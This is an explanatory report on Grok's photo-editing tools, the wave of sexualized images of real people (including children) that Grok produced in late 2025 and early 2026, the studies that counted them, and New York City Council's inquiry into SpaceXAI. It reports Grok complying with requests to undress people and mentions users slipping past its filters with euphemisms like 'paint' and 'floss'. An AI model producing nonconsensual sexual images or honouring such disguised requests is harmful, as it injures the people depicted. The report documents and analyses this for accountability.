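# Grok's image generation and editing, and New York's scrutiny of it in 2026

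## Grok, its owner and the New York dispute in outline

Grok is the AI system inside the social network X. It answers questions, generates pictures from written descriptions and edits photographs. Since December 2025 its maker, SpaceXAI, has faced complaints in many countries because users had Grok produce sexual pictures of real people, including children, without consent. In New York the complaints came to a head at a City Council hearing on the risks of AI in general, from cybersecurity to economic stability. The Council, the city's legislature, invited five AI companies to testify on October 5, 2026, and four came. SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena (a legal order to testify), and agreed to appear on October 16 only after the Council said it would ask a judge to enforce the order, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026),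 which relays reporting by CNBC. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, then rejected the company's testimony as not credible, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE carried in Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX* (2026).

### One company, four names

Elon Musk, who also founded the rocket company SpaceX, started the AI company as xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. It released the first version of Grok that November. Grok could make images from August 2024 and edit uploaded photographs from March 2025.

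Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X. On March 28, 2025, his company xAI acquired X Corp., which runs the network, in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion after debt and xAI at $80 billion. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought the combined company for stock, valuing it at $250 billion.

The company kept the name xAI for about five months after SpaceX bought it in February, and became SpaceXAI only in July 2026. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) describes SpaceXAI as the company that came out of SpaceX's merger with xAI, which is a fair account of the business but could lead a reader to think that the name dates from February. President Donald Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, and on October 4 Musk agreed, in reply to a user on X, to change the company's name to match. By October 13 its website carried the new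 brand, SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The witness who appeared on October 16 therefore spoke for a company that had just dropped the name SpaceXAI, while the Council went on using it.

Varying company names make the coverage hard to follow. Lawsuits from early 2026 name xAI, while headlines about the hearings often use only SpaceX. Both names refer to the same AI business or its parent. SpaceXAI, the name the Council used when it summoned the business, is the simplest label for it at every date.

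When the wave of sexualized images appeared in December 2025 and January 2026, xAI had owned X for about nine months, and SpaceX did not yet own either company. SpaceX became the parent of both shortly afterward. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November 2026, although it had not owned either company when the images appeared.

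### Why it matters that one company owns the generator and the network

Image generators and the social networks where people post the resulting pictures usually belong to different companies. The generator's maker then has no control over where users post a picture, but if the generator fails to block a prohibited one, the network's moderators may still catch it.

Grok on X removed that separation. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, ask Grok for a change, and have Grok post the altered picture publicly in the same conversation, where the person in the photograph and other readers could see it at once. SpaceXAI controlled both the image generator and the platform, so it had an unusual ability to block a picture when Grok was making it, before Grok posted it, or afterwards on X. That control also makes it harder for the company to present itself as a bystander to either the making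 or the publishing of a picture. Much of the later argument in court concerns this dual role, because Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for content that others supply, does not easily cover a picture that the service's own AI system produced.

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the company weakened its protections to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". His lawsuit has yet to go to trial. But ownership of X does explain how an image tool could reach so many people so quickly, because the platform already had the users and the photographs.

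SpaceXAI puts the responsibility on users. In the statement that Barmann quotes, it calls child sexual abuse material abhorrent, says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and wants the individuals who try to make such material prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law". The two positions are compatible, because a user can commit a crime with a tool whose maker was careless. But they lead to very different remedies, and most of the disputes over Grok are about how much weight to give each.

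The argument from ownership has limits, because Grok also runs on its own website and apps. Users made sexual images there without using X, and some were more explicit than those that appeared on X. The rules also differed between services and features despite the common ownership. When X restricted Grok's image replies to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, non-paying users could still alter photographs through a separate editing button on X, and on the Grok website and app.

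### What the terms mean

*Image generation* creates a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. Any person shown may be invented. *Image editing* changes an existing picture, often a photograph of a real person, according to the user's written instructions. SpaceXAI offers both, along with short videos, under the name Grok Imagine. The best-known complaints about Grok concern editing. A request as short as "put her in a bikini" could be enough to alter a woman's photograph while keeping her face.

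The words for the pictures themselves are easy to mix up, and a good deal hangs on the differences.

A *sexualized image* shows a person in a sexual way, whether nude or not. This is the broadest term and the one researchers tend to count. Some include images of people in bikinis or transparent clothing, while others look for nudity or sexual acts, so two counts of Grok's sexualized images may differ widely without either being wrong.

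A *nonconsensual intimate image* is a nude or sexual picture, real or AI-made, of an identifiable person that somebody made or shared without that person's consent. If friends and colleagues recognize the person in it, it makes no difference to her that she never posed for it. Each law has its own definition, and exactly what it covers matters especially for Grok because so many of the requests stopped short of full nudity. In April 2026, Canadian legislators amended a criminal-law bill to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" intimate images. They voted down a further proposal to cover people in other sexualized or humiliating scenes, such as in transparent swimwear or with blood and bruises added, both of which users had requested from Grok.

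*Child sexual abuse material* is sexual imagery of minors, including AI-made imagery where the law covers it. Consent is irrelevant to the definition because a child cannot give it. A study may count an altered picture of a teenager in a swimsuit as sexualized even if it does not meet a given criminal statute's definition of abuse material, so a count of sexualized images is not a count of crimes.

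The terms overlap. A nude picture of an adult who does not exist is sexualized, but it does not show an identifiable person or a child. A photograph of a real woman edited to put her in a bikini is sexualized, and whether it is also a nonconsensual intimate image depends on which law applies. An explicit picture made from a schoolgirl's photograph can fall under all of these terms.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop a prohibited image from being made, shown or spread. A system can refuse the request, check the image before the user sees it, or find and remove the image once it is on the network. Limits on who may use a feature are arguably safeguards too. Charging for image editing reduces the number of people who can do it and ties requests to a payment record, but subscribers can still ask for prohibited images. Jones alleges that SpaceXAI removed safeguards that were standard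 in the industry, while the company's witness told the Council that Grok had strict controls. Both claims can be tested only against what Grok produced.

### The city and the state

The New York City Council makes local law for more than eight million people and is part of the city's government, which is separate from the state's. Its 51 members elect a Speaker. A bill carries an "Intro" number until it becomes law, and the mayor can sign or veto what the Council passes. Committees do much of the detailed work. The Committee on Technology, chaired by Carmen De La Rosa, heard from SpaceXAI on October 16. The earlier hearing, on October 5, was a Committee of the Whole, a rare sitting of all the members.

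City law can do more than regulate the city's own affairs. In November 2025, according to a New York City Council (2025) news release, members created a new ground on which survivors of gender-motivated violence can sue, after a court found that existing city law did not cover some of their claims. The Council also announced a framework for overseeing the city's own use of AI. Such a framework is easier for a city to write than rules for a private company in Texas whose product people use all over the world, because city agencies already answer to the city.

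The Council also cannot by itself force an unwilling witness to appear. If someone ignores a subpoena, the Council can ask the New York State Supreme Court to enforce it, as Stan notes. Despite its name, that court is the state's main trial court, and the highest court is the Court of Appeals. Private lawsuits also begin in the State Supreme Court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI there in January 2026 over sexualized images that users had made with Grok from her photographs. Her case is separate from the Council's inquiry.

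The state legislature in Albany consists of a Senate and an Assembly, and a bill that passes both goes to the governor. The New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Holds Legislative Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a hearing she led in January 2026 on private companies' use of AI in high-risk settings where it helps make critical decisions. That hearing was separate from the Council's hearings in October. State law can displace a city law that conflicts with it, and federal law can displace both. This is called preemption, and it limits what the Council can demand of Grok.

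The state attorney general, Letitia James, enforces state law and can take companies to court. State lawmakers were on poor terms with X well before the Council's subpoena. In an earlier letter to a representative of X, published on the New York State Senate's website, the sponsors of a social media bill explained that it would require large platforms to report their terms of service to the attorney general, including whether and how they define hate speech and extremism. The bill was then awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. The sponsors turned down a request from X's side, citing the record of the company and of Musk. That dispute concerned hatred and misinformation, not images.

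Virginia offers a clearer example of what an attorney general can seek. Jones is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation of the state's Consumer Protection Act, with the number to be proved at trial. Both Virginia and Oregon also want added safeguards on Grok. A Council hearing carries no such penalties, but it can put sworn testimony on the record, draw public attention and help members write bills.

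### Main events from December 2025 to early December 2026

- **December 2025:** Requests to sexualize photographs of women, and in some cases of children, become a trend among Grok's users on X.
- **January 9, 2026:** X limits Grok's image replies to paying subscribers.
- **January 14, 2026:** SpaceXAI announces that users on X can no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing; California's attorney general opens an investigation.
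- **January 15, 2026:** Ashley St. Clair sues in New York State Supreme Court.
- **February 2, 2026:** SpaceX buys the company, which already owns X.
- **March 16, 2026:** Three teenagers from Tennessee sue in California over sexual images made from pictures of them.
- **September 28, 2026:** The New York City Council subpoenas SpaceXAI.
- **October 5, 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI testify before the Council; SpaceXAI does not appear.
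- **October 16, 2026:** SpaceXAI testifies, and Speaker Menin rejects its testimony.
- **November 23, 2026:** Virginia and Oregon sue over Grok's images.

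## How Grok makes and edits images from a text prompt

Suppose a man posts a holiday photograph on X, and a friend asks Grok to "put this person in a raincoat". An image model works with numbers, so software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The photograph is already a grid of numbers, with values for red, green and blue at each pixel. That grid is large, so another program usually compresses it into a smaller one that keeps the shapes, the colors and most of the detail in the face.

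The model then generates a new picture that should fit both the sentence and the photograph. Most systems produce the whole scene again instead of pasting a coat over the man's shirt. The words steer the result toward a raincoat, and the photograph toward the same man on the same beach. The model uses patterns from its training pictures to fill in details the photograph doesn't show, such as how the coat should hang from his shoulders. A decoder converts the result back into pixels, and Grok shows the picture to the friend or posts it, depending on where the friend asked.

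Grok also makes images from text alone, using the same process without the photograph. Most image generators use either diffusion or autoregressive generation for the central step, and Grok has used a model of each kind.

### Diffusion: removing noise step by step

Engineers train a diffusion model by spoiling pictures and having a neural network work out the damage. They take a real picture, mix it with random static, and adjust the network until its estimate of what they mixed in is good. In its simplest form the mixture is

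xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the static, and t is the share of static, from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (nothing but static). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, which the formulas below call c. It learns to estimate v = ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the picture to the static. To generate an image, the computer starts from pure static and takes small steps of size s the other way:

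xₜ₋ₛ = xₜ − s · v(xₜ, t, c)

Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 0.8 and the static at that spot is −0.4. Halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The direction v is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A step of 0.25 back toward the image therefore brings the pixel to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and another brings it to 0.8, the true value. In actual use, the model doesn't have the true value, so it estimates the direction from the static and the prompt. Each estimate is slightly wrong, and the model makes a new one at the next step. The early steps mostly determine the layout of the scene, and the later ones the detail.

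To edit a photograph, the model needs the photograph as well as the prompt. One method adds a good deal of static to the holiday picture, but not enough to hide it completely, and then removes the static using the new prompt. Enough of the man's pose and the line of the beach remains to guide the result. Another method leaves the photograph intact and feeds it to the network at every step as part of c. This generally preserves a face better, because the network always has the original to work from.

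### Autoregressive generation: predicting the picture piece by piece

An autoregressive model builds a picture in the way a language model builds a sentence, by predicting the next token from all the earlier ones. A picture has no words, so a program called a tokenizer first has to turn it into a sequence. Take a tiny picture of four by four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 9 (white), and cut it into four blocks:

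```
9 8 | 9 9
9 9 | 8 9
----+----
1 0 | 9 1
0 0 | 8 0
```

The tokenizer has a codebook, a numbered list of standard blocks. In this example, block 0 is all black, block 1 is all white, block 2 is white on the left and black on the right, and block 3 is white above and black below. The tokenizer replaces each block of the picture with the number of the most similar standard block. Read from left to right and top to bottom, the picture becomes the sequence 1, 1, 0, 2.

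Reducing sixteen numbers to four tokens loses some detail. When the decoder turns the tokens back into pixels, every 8 comes back as a 9 and every 1 as a 0. Small losses like these are one reason an edit can slightly change a face even when the user asked only for a coat.

If z₁ to zₙ are the tokens, the model assigns the whole picture the probability

p(z₁, …, zₙ | c) = p(z₁ | c) × p(z₂ | z₁, c) × … × p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁, c)

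Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and every token before it. If the four factors in the example were 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the model would produce exactly this picture one time in twenty. To generate a picture, the computer draws a token according to the first probability, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this for each following token until the picture is complete. Because the draws are random, the same prompt gives a different image each time.

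Real tokenizers work the same way at a much larger scale. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, divided into blocks of 16 by 16, becomes a sequence of 4,096 tokens, and the codebook, which the software learns from data, may have thousands of entries. For an edit, c contains the photograph's tokens as well as the words. The sequence starts with the holiday picture, followed by "put this person in a raincoat", and the model then generates the new picture one token at a time.

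### From a borrowed model to Grok Imagine

Grok first generated images in August 2024, when Grok-2 launched. The journalist Jess Weatherbed reported at the time that the image generator ran on FLUX.1, a model made by another company, Black Forest Labs, and that users could publish the results directly to X. FLUX.1 belongs to the diffusion family and uses the straight-line mixture described above.

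The fullest public history of what followed is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It reports the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses and draws in part on written answers from the companies. According to the Commissioner, image generation was at first available only through the Grok chat inside X.

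In December 2024 SpaceXAI introduced its own image model, Aurora. The announcement, xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), describes an "autoregressive mixture-of-experts network" that predicts the next token in data where text and images alternate. A mixture-of-experts network runs only a few of its many parts for each token, which reduces the computation a large model needs. SpaceXAI trained Aurora on "billions of examples from the internet" and advertised its realistic portraits and its accurate rendering of text, logos and real-world subjects. Tom's Guide's *Grok Aurora image generator is live* reported that Aurora seemed to have completely replaced Flux in Grok. heise online's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok* noted that, after the switch, the status of the partnership with Black Forest Labs, the German company that supplied Flux, was unknown.

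The Aurora announcement also promised that users would soon be able to upload their own pictures, and showed a photograph of a cat redrawn in anime style. On February 1, 2025, TestingCatalog spotted a button for editing images that Grok had made. Users could edit uploaded photographs from March. That month SpaceXAI also let the @Grok account on X make images from text, and about a month later, according to the Commissioner, let it edit images. According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), X's mobile app had an editing menu for pictures in posts by April at the latest. Users had therefore been able to alter a stranger's photograph on X for about eight months when the wave of sexualized images began.

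Grok Imagine replaced Aurora in July 2025. The Commissioner singles out one improvement, that Imagine kept a person's face more faithfully when it edited a picture. Imagine also made video, at first six-second clips with sound.

It came with several modes, including one that SpaceXAI called "spicy", which let users generate photos and videos with nudity and other sexual content. The company intended its safeguards to block fake nudes of real people, but users got past them almost immediately. A generator that allows some nudity has to tell real adults from invented ones and adults from minors, which is much harder to judge from a picture than whether it contains nudity. The spicy mode does not fully explain the events of December 2025, because many of the best-known requests were ordinary written replies to @Grok that asked it to put someone in a bikini and needed no special mode.

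Most of the updates in early 2026 concerned video. SpaceXAI opened Imagine to outside developers on January 28 with xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026). TechSpot reported that version 1.0 followed within days and made clips of up to ten seconds, and that the company put the output of the previous 30 days at about 1.245 billion videos. That figure covers videos of every kind, so it indicates overall use but doesn't measure abuse. The Tech Outlook's *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5* covered a June model that turns a still image into a moving clip. A photograph of a person can therefore be used to make a video of them as easily as a new picture.

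The image model Grok used in late 2026 dates from August 7. xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026) presents editing as a central purpose and describes tools for changing "exactly what you mean and nothing else". A user can point at a man's shirt, for example, and have the model change only that, or combine up to five source pictures into one image. The company cited Arena, a public leaderboard that ranked the model second in the world for both generating and editing images.

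On November 14 SpaceXAI moved image and video creation into the main Grok assistant. This changed where people find the tools but involved no new model, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). The same month the company laid off most of the Imagine team, around 60 people, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. It is unclear whether the layoffs will slow work on the safeguards as well as on the models.

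### What SpaceXAI has kept to itself

The company disclosed little about Aurora beyond its general design. The announcement doesn't give the model's size, describe the tokenizer or list the sources of those billions of examples. The company disclosed less about Image 2.0. The launch post covers tools, templates and rankings but not the architecture, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model now generates the raincoat by diffusion, token by token, or through some combination of the two.

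The lack of information about the training data is probably the more serious gap. A generator can combine things that never appeared together in its training pictures, such as one person's face and another's body, so the data affects what it can be made to produce. Outsiders have to infer from the pictures users obtained how readily Grok would make a prohibited picture without its filters. The November announcement also gave no prices, usage limits or list of countries, as TecStudio observed.

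### Why a photograph raises the risk

To get a picture of a particular person from words alone, a user has to identify that person, normally by name, and the training data has to contain enough pictures under that name for the model to reproduce the face. A schoolteacher or a neighbor almost never meets that condition, but celebrities do. The gallery at Aurora's launch included Musk as a character in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*.

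When a user edits a photograph, the photograph supplies the face, so the user can write "this person" and depict a private individual as easily as a film star. Software can compare a written prompt with a list of names, but that check would miss the raincoat request, which contains no name. Similarly, a text prompt for a picture of a child normally has to include some word for a child, but an edit request can leave the age to the photograph, and then only a check of the image itself could detect that the subject is a child. Users can also describe the change in harmless-looking words. SpaceXAI and X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that users had obtained explicit images with words such as "paint" and "floss".

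Better models make abusive edits more convincing because they preserve a person's likeness more accurately. Ordinary edits need that accuracy too. For example, a user who asks the model to put a man in a raincoat wants him to still look like himself. If the request is sexual, the same accuracy makes the victim recognizable to her family and her employer.

Grok did not create the ability to alter other people's photographs, which is a fair objection to blaming it in particular. As 80 Level acknowledged in its report on X's new editing button, anyone could already download a picture and upload it to another generator. But the button shortened that process to a click, and effort greatly affects how many people do something on impulse. A separate generator also would not have posted the result under the victim's own photograph. Generating images from text can also cause harm, since a prompt can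 name an actress or describe a child who does not exist.

### Where users can ask, and where the picture goes

The company offers several ways to reach the same image tools, and they differ in ways that affect the person in the photograph.

The most public way to use Grok is to reply to a post and tag @Grok. The @Grok account belongs to SpaceXAI, which told the Canadian investigators that "in many ways" it resembles any other user account. Its replies on a public thread were public by default, so the user did not have to choose to publish them. Other readers could also copy the wording of the request.

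The "Edit image" button reached the web version of X on December 23 and 24, 2025. According to Roboin, it appeared on pictures in posts, no matter who had posted them. The Commissioner said that clicking it sent the user to Grok's own website to edit the picture, and that the user could then download the result or post it on X. 80 Level found options to publish the picture in a new post or as a reply to the original. Publishing a picture this way took one more small decision than with @Grok.

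People had little control over whether Grok edited pictures of them. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that X offered no way to opt out. Some users suggested posting pictures as GIFs, which did not show the edit button but had lower image quality. Nightshade and Glaze, programs that alter a picture to spoil its use in AI training, gave no protection because Grok can edit a picture without being trained on it. X later added a setting described as blocking changes by Grok, but it only stopped people from tagging the chatbot to request edits and left other ways of editing available, according to Weatherbed in *X's New Feature Claims to Block Grok from Editing Photos*. SpaceXAI and X both told the Commissioner that they had no process, in any of Grok's consumer services, for obtaining consent from people who appear in deepfakes, which are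 realistic images made or altered by AI.

Users can also upload any saved photograph to the Grok chat inside X or to Grok's separate website and apps. Other people can see the result only if the user shares a link or posts the picture somewhere. The picture does not automatically appear among the victim's followers, which is better for her, but she may never learn that it exists.

In April 2026, X added another photo editor to the window where users write new posts, so they can change a picture before publishing it. The editor can blur faces and follow written instructions. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* contrasts it with the earlier "freewheeling" practice of tagging Grok under anyone's post.

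Developers can also send requests to Grok's models directly from their own programs. According to xAI's *Image Editing*, a program can supply the source picture as an uploaded file or as the web address of any public image, then submit each result for further edits. A clothing shop could use this to show a customer wearing its raincoats. xAI's price notes set a flat fee per generated image, plus a charge for the source picture when the request is an edit. The finished image goes back to the developer's program, which can display it on a service that SpaceXAI does not run.

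The table compares the main routes as they stood before SpaceXAI began limiting image tools to paying customers in January 2026. The developer route always charged a fee, and its entry instead describes the Imagine version from later that month.

| Entry point | Who could use it | Whose photograph | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply to @Grok | Any X user | Anyone's, from a post on X | In the same thread, public by default |
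| "Edit image" button on X | Any X user | Anyone's, from a post on X | On Grok's website, until the user downloads or posts it |
| Grok chat inside X | Any X user | Any picture the user uploads | In the user's chat, or to people with a link |
| Grok website and apps | Anyone with an account | Any picture the user uploads | In the user's account, or to people with a link |
| Developer interface | Developers who pay per image | Any uploaded file or public web image | In the developer's own program |

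## How many sexualized images Grok made in December 2025 and January 2026

The highest estimate is about three million sexualized images in eleven days. The New York Times more cautiously estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days, counting only images of women. Both estimates cover only what the @Grok account posted publicly on X, because outsiders could not collect Grok's other output in bulk. SpaceXAI presumably has records of the rest, but neither it nor X responded to the newspaper's requests for comment.

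### The first counts

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that @Grok posted from December 25 to January 1. About 8,500 users had requested the images, which Bouchaud collected without filtering for content. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. About 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those showed people who looked like women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions.

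Gemini also classified 2% of the images, or roughly 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. This group includes fully dressed people as well as 18-year-olds, who are adults, so the 2% is not the share of sexualized images of children. Bouchaud reviewed the group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, 0.15% of the whole sample.

Two other early counts were much narrower. Copyleaks, which makes AI-detection software, observed a stream of Grok's images on December 31 and saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called this estimate conservative. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reviewed public requests to Grok over ten minutes around midday US Eastern Time on January 2 and counted 102 attempts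 to have it put people, mostly young women, in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in seven more. The other 74 may not all have been refusals, because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes and Reuters could not always establish how an exchange ended.

Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analyzed the @Grok account's images over 24 hours from January 5 to 6. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", meaning they digitally undressed someone. Bloomberg published her results in an article that The Star reprinted as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images overall were sexualized. The article doesn't explain how she classified the images.

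### The estimates in the millions

The figure of three million comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X from December 29 through January 8. They counted an image as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. An AI tool applied this definition and labeled 12,995 images, or 65%, as sexualized. The researchers used an AI-assisted process to find images of children, checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18, and counted 101 such images.

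The newspaper article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that at least 41% of Grok's posts from December 31 to January 8, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women. Tweet Binder, an analytics company, supplied the total for that period, more than 4.4 million images. The reporters ran 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and another to identify which were sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand.

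Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who suspect the Center of bias can take some reassurance from the newspaper's separate analysis, which also produced a figure well over a million.

Tweet Binder's data also show that the surge was sudden. Grok posted only 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, about a fourteenth as many as during the surge. Yet minimal attire was already common in Bouchaud's sample, which mostly covers dates before the surge. This suggests that users were asking for much the same things as before, in far greater numbers, although the sample may be weighted toward its last two days. All the large counts cover mainly January, and December before the surge is poorly measured.

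### How exact is three million?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate scaled up its sample in one step. The sexualized share was

p = 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.650

and the unrounded total behind its figures is about 4.62 million images, so the estimate is 0.650 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million. For a random sample of n images, the usual 95% margin of error on a share is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.650 × 0.350 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.0066

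The margin of sampling error is about two-thirds of a percentage point, or 31,000 images, which gives a range of roughly 2.97 to 3.03 million, or 1% either way.

For children, the share is 101 ÷ 20,000, or about 0.5%, which scales up to an estimated 23,338 images. The same formula gives a margin of about 4,500 images, almost a fifth of the estimate, for a range of about 18,800 to 27,900. When something is rare, the relative margin depends almost entirely on the number of cases found rather than the sample size. Here it is close to 1.96 ÷ √101, or 19.5%. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the estimate into one sexualized image of a child every 41 seconds. With the margin included, it is one every 34 to 51 seconds.

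Labeling mistakes probably affect the estimate of three million more than sampling error does. The Center gives its AI tool an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of flagged images that really are sexualized with the share of sexualized images that the tool flags. A tool with that score could flag about a tenth too many images or a tenth too few, so the true total could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million. That range is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling. The estimate of 23,000 images of children may well be low, because the manual check removed false alarms but could not recover images that the AI-assisted process had missed, and the researchers left out anyone who was not clearly under 18.

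Bouchaud's 30 images and the Center's 101 came from samples of the same size, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. More plausible reasons are that the Center also counted sexual poses and situations, regardless of clothing, and that its sample covered the height of the surge.

### Why the counts differ

Converting each result into an hourly average makes the counts easier to compare.

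| Count | Dates | What it covers | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, in Indicator | December 31 | Nonconsensual sexualized images in the stream it observed | About 60 |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on January 2 | Bikini requests that Grok fully met | About 130 |
| Oh, in The Star | January 5–6 | Suggestive or undressing images | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31–January 8 | Sexualized images of women | About 8,300 |
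| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29–January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | About 11,400 |

The two lowest figures are low mostly because they are based on little material. The Reuters journalists looked for one kind of request over a ten-minute period and said they could not determine the full scale.

The two largest studies nearly agree on how many images Grok posted, but the Center classed 65% as sexualized and the reporters 41%, partly because the reporters left out men. If women made up 81% of the Center's sexualized images, as they did of Bouchaud's images of minimal attire, the Center's count for women would be about 2.4 million, still 600,000 more than the reporters' count. That gap probably comes mostly from the definitions. The Center counted anyone in swimwear, whereas the reporters asked whether the image was sexual and deliberately kept their estimate low.

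Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the estimate of three million. At 6,700 an hour, Grok would have made about 160,000 sexualized images a day, or 1.8 million in eleven days. (The newspaper's figure is also 1.8 million, but only by coincidence, since it covers nine days and only women.) A stricter definition is unlikely to explain the gap, because Oh classed a larger share of Grok's images as sexualized than the Center did. If her 85% applies to the same day, her total was about 7,900 images an hour, whereas Tweet Binder's data imply more than 20,000.

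So either January 5 to 6 was a quiet day or Oh's collection missed many images. The second seems more likely, because X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on January 6 that a surge over four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, although he didn't mention images. Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour is therefore best treated as a minimum.

It is also the source of a popular comparison, that Grok made 84 times as many such images as the five leading deepfake websites combined. According to Bloomberg, the "other top five websites" averaged 79 new AI undressing images an hour in the same period, and Grok's 6,700 is about 85 times that. But the article doesn't make clear whether 79 was the average for each site or the total for all five. If it was the average for each site, the five together made 395 an hour, and Grok made about 17 times as many. "84 times the average"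 is a fair reading of the article, but the popular comparison assumes that 79 was the total. The comparison is also uneven, because Oh's figure for Grok includes suggestive images and the figure for the websites covers only undressing images.

### Images outside the public replies

Grok's website and app produced more explicit material, but no one has a total for them. AI Forensics reviewed about 800 items it had recovered from the two services, and *Wired* reported the results on January 7. Just under a tenth of the items appeared to show minors sexually, and some of these were photorealistic. The group could review only what it had recovered, so this proportion can't be generalized to everything users made there. The group's follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes two thousand user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual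 activity, and some of it showed people the group suspected were minors.

In June, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relayed a report that sexual and other "NSFW" (not safe for work) uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that may be lawful, such as sexual conversation or pictures of invented adults. Still, if the share is even roughly right, the public replies on X showed only a small part of how people used Grok for sexual content.

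### Counts after the January limits

X restricted Grok's image tools on January 9 and again on January 14. AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10% of @Grok's images by January 13 and 14, down from about half around New Year. The total number of images also fell sharply once only paying subscribers could request them, so the number of sexualized images on X probably fell even more steeply than their share.

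The most thorough later count is in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The three researchers, at Delft University of Technology, used ten accounts to sample @Grok's replies page at random times from February 19 to March 27. They collected about two million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model could examine 50,041 of these and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. One researcher reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of those the model examined.

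The Center's 65% and Fontana and colleagues' 3% are based on different criteria, so they don't show that the problem shrank. The Center counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request, a real person and a picture that complied with the request. They have no comparable data from before the limits and say that they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. They do show that such images kept appearing throughout the five weeks, on some days in more than 4% of the image conversations.

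Their study also gives some idea of how far to trust automatic labels. The reviewer rejected 42% of the conversations the model had flagged, so a count that relied on the model alone would have been 1.7 times the reviewed count. The earlier counts need not be that far off, because spotting a bikini is easier than judging a request, a real person's identity and a result together. The study's figure could also be too low, because the model could not load the images in 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them. Even if every one of those had been an intimate image, the share would have been under 6%.

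The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases.

### Consent, victims and refusals

None of the January totals is a count of nonconsensual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so its three million includes images that adults made from their own pictures, images made from photographs that were already sexualized, and images of people who don't exist. The number of such images is unknown, but there are hints that consent was rare. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. Among those that were replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post, though that figure covers every use of Grok, including ordinary questions. The Delft researchers examined the wording of their 1,526 confirmed cases and found only 57 in which users presented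 themselves as the person in the picture, though wording cannot prove consent or its absence.

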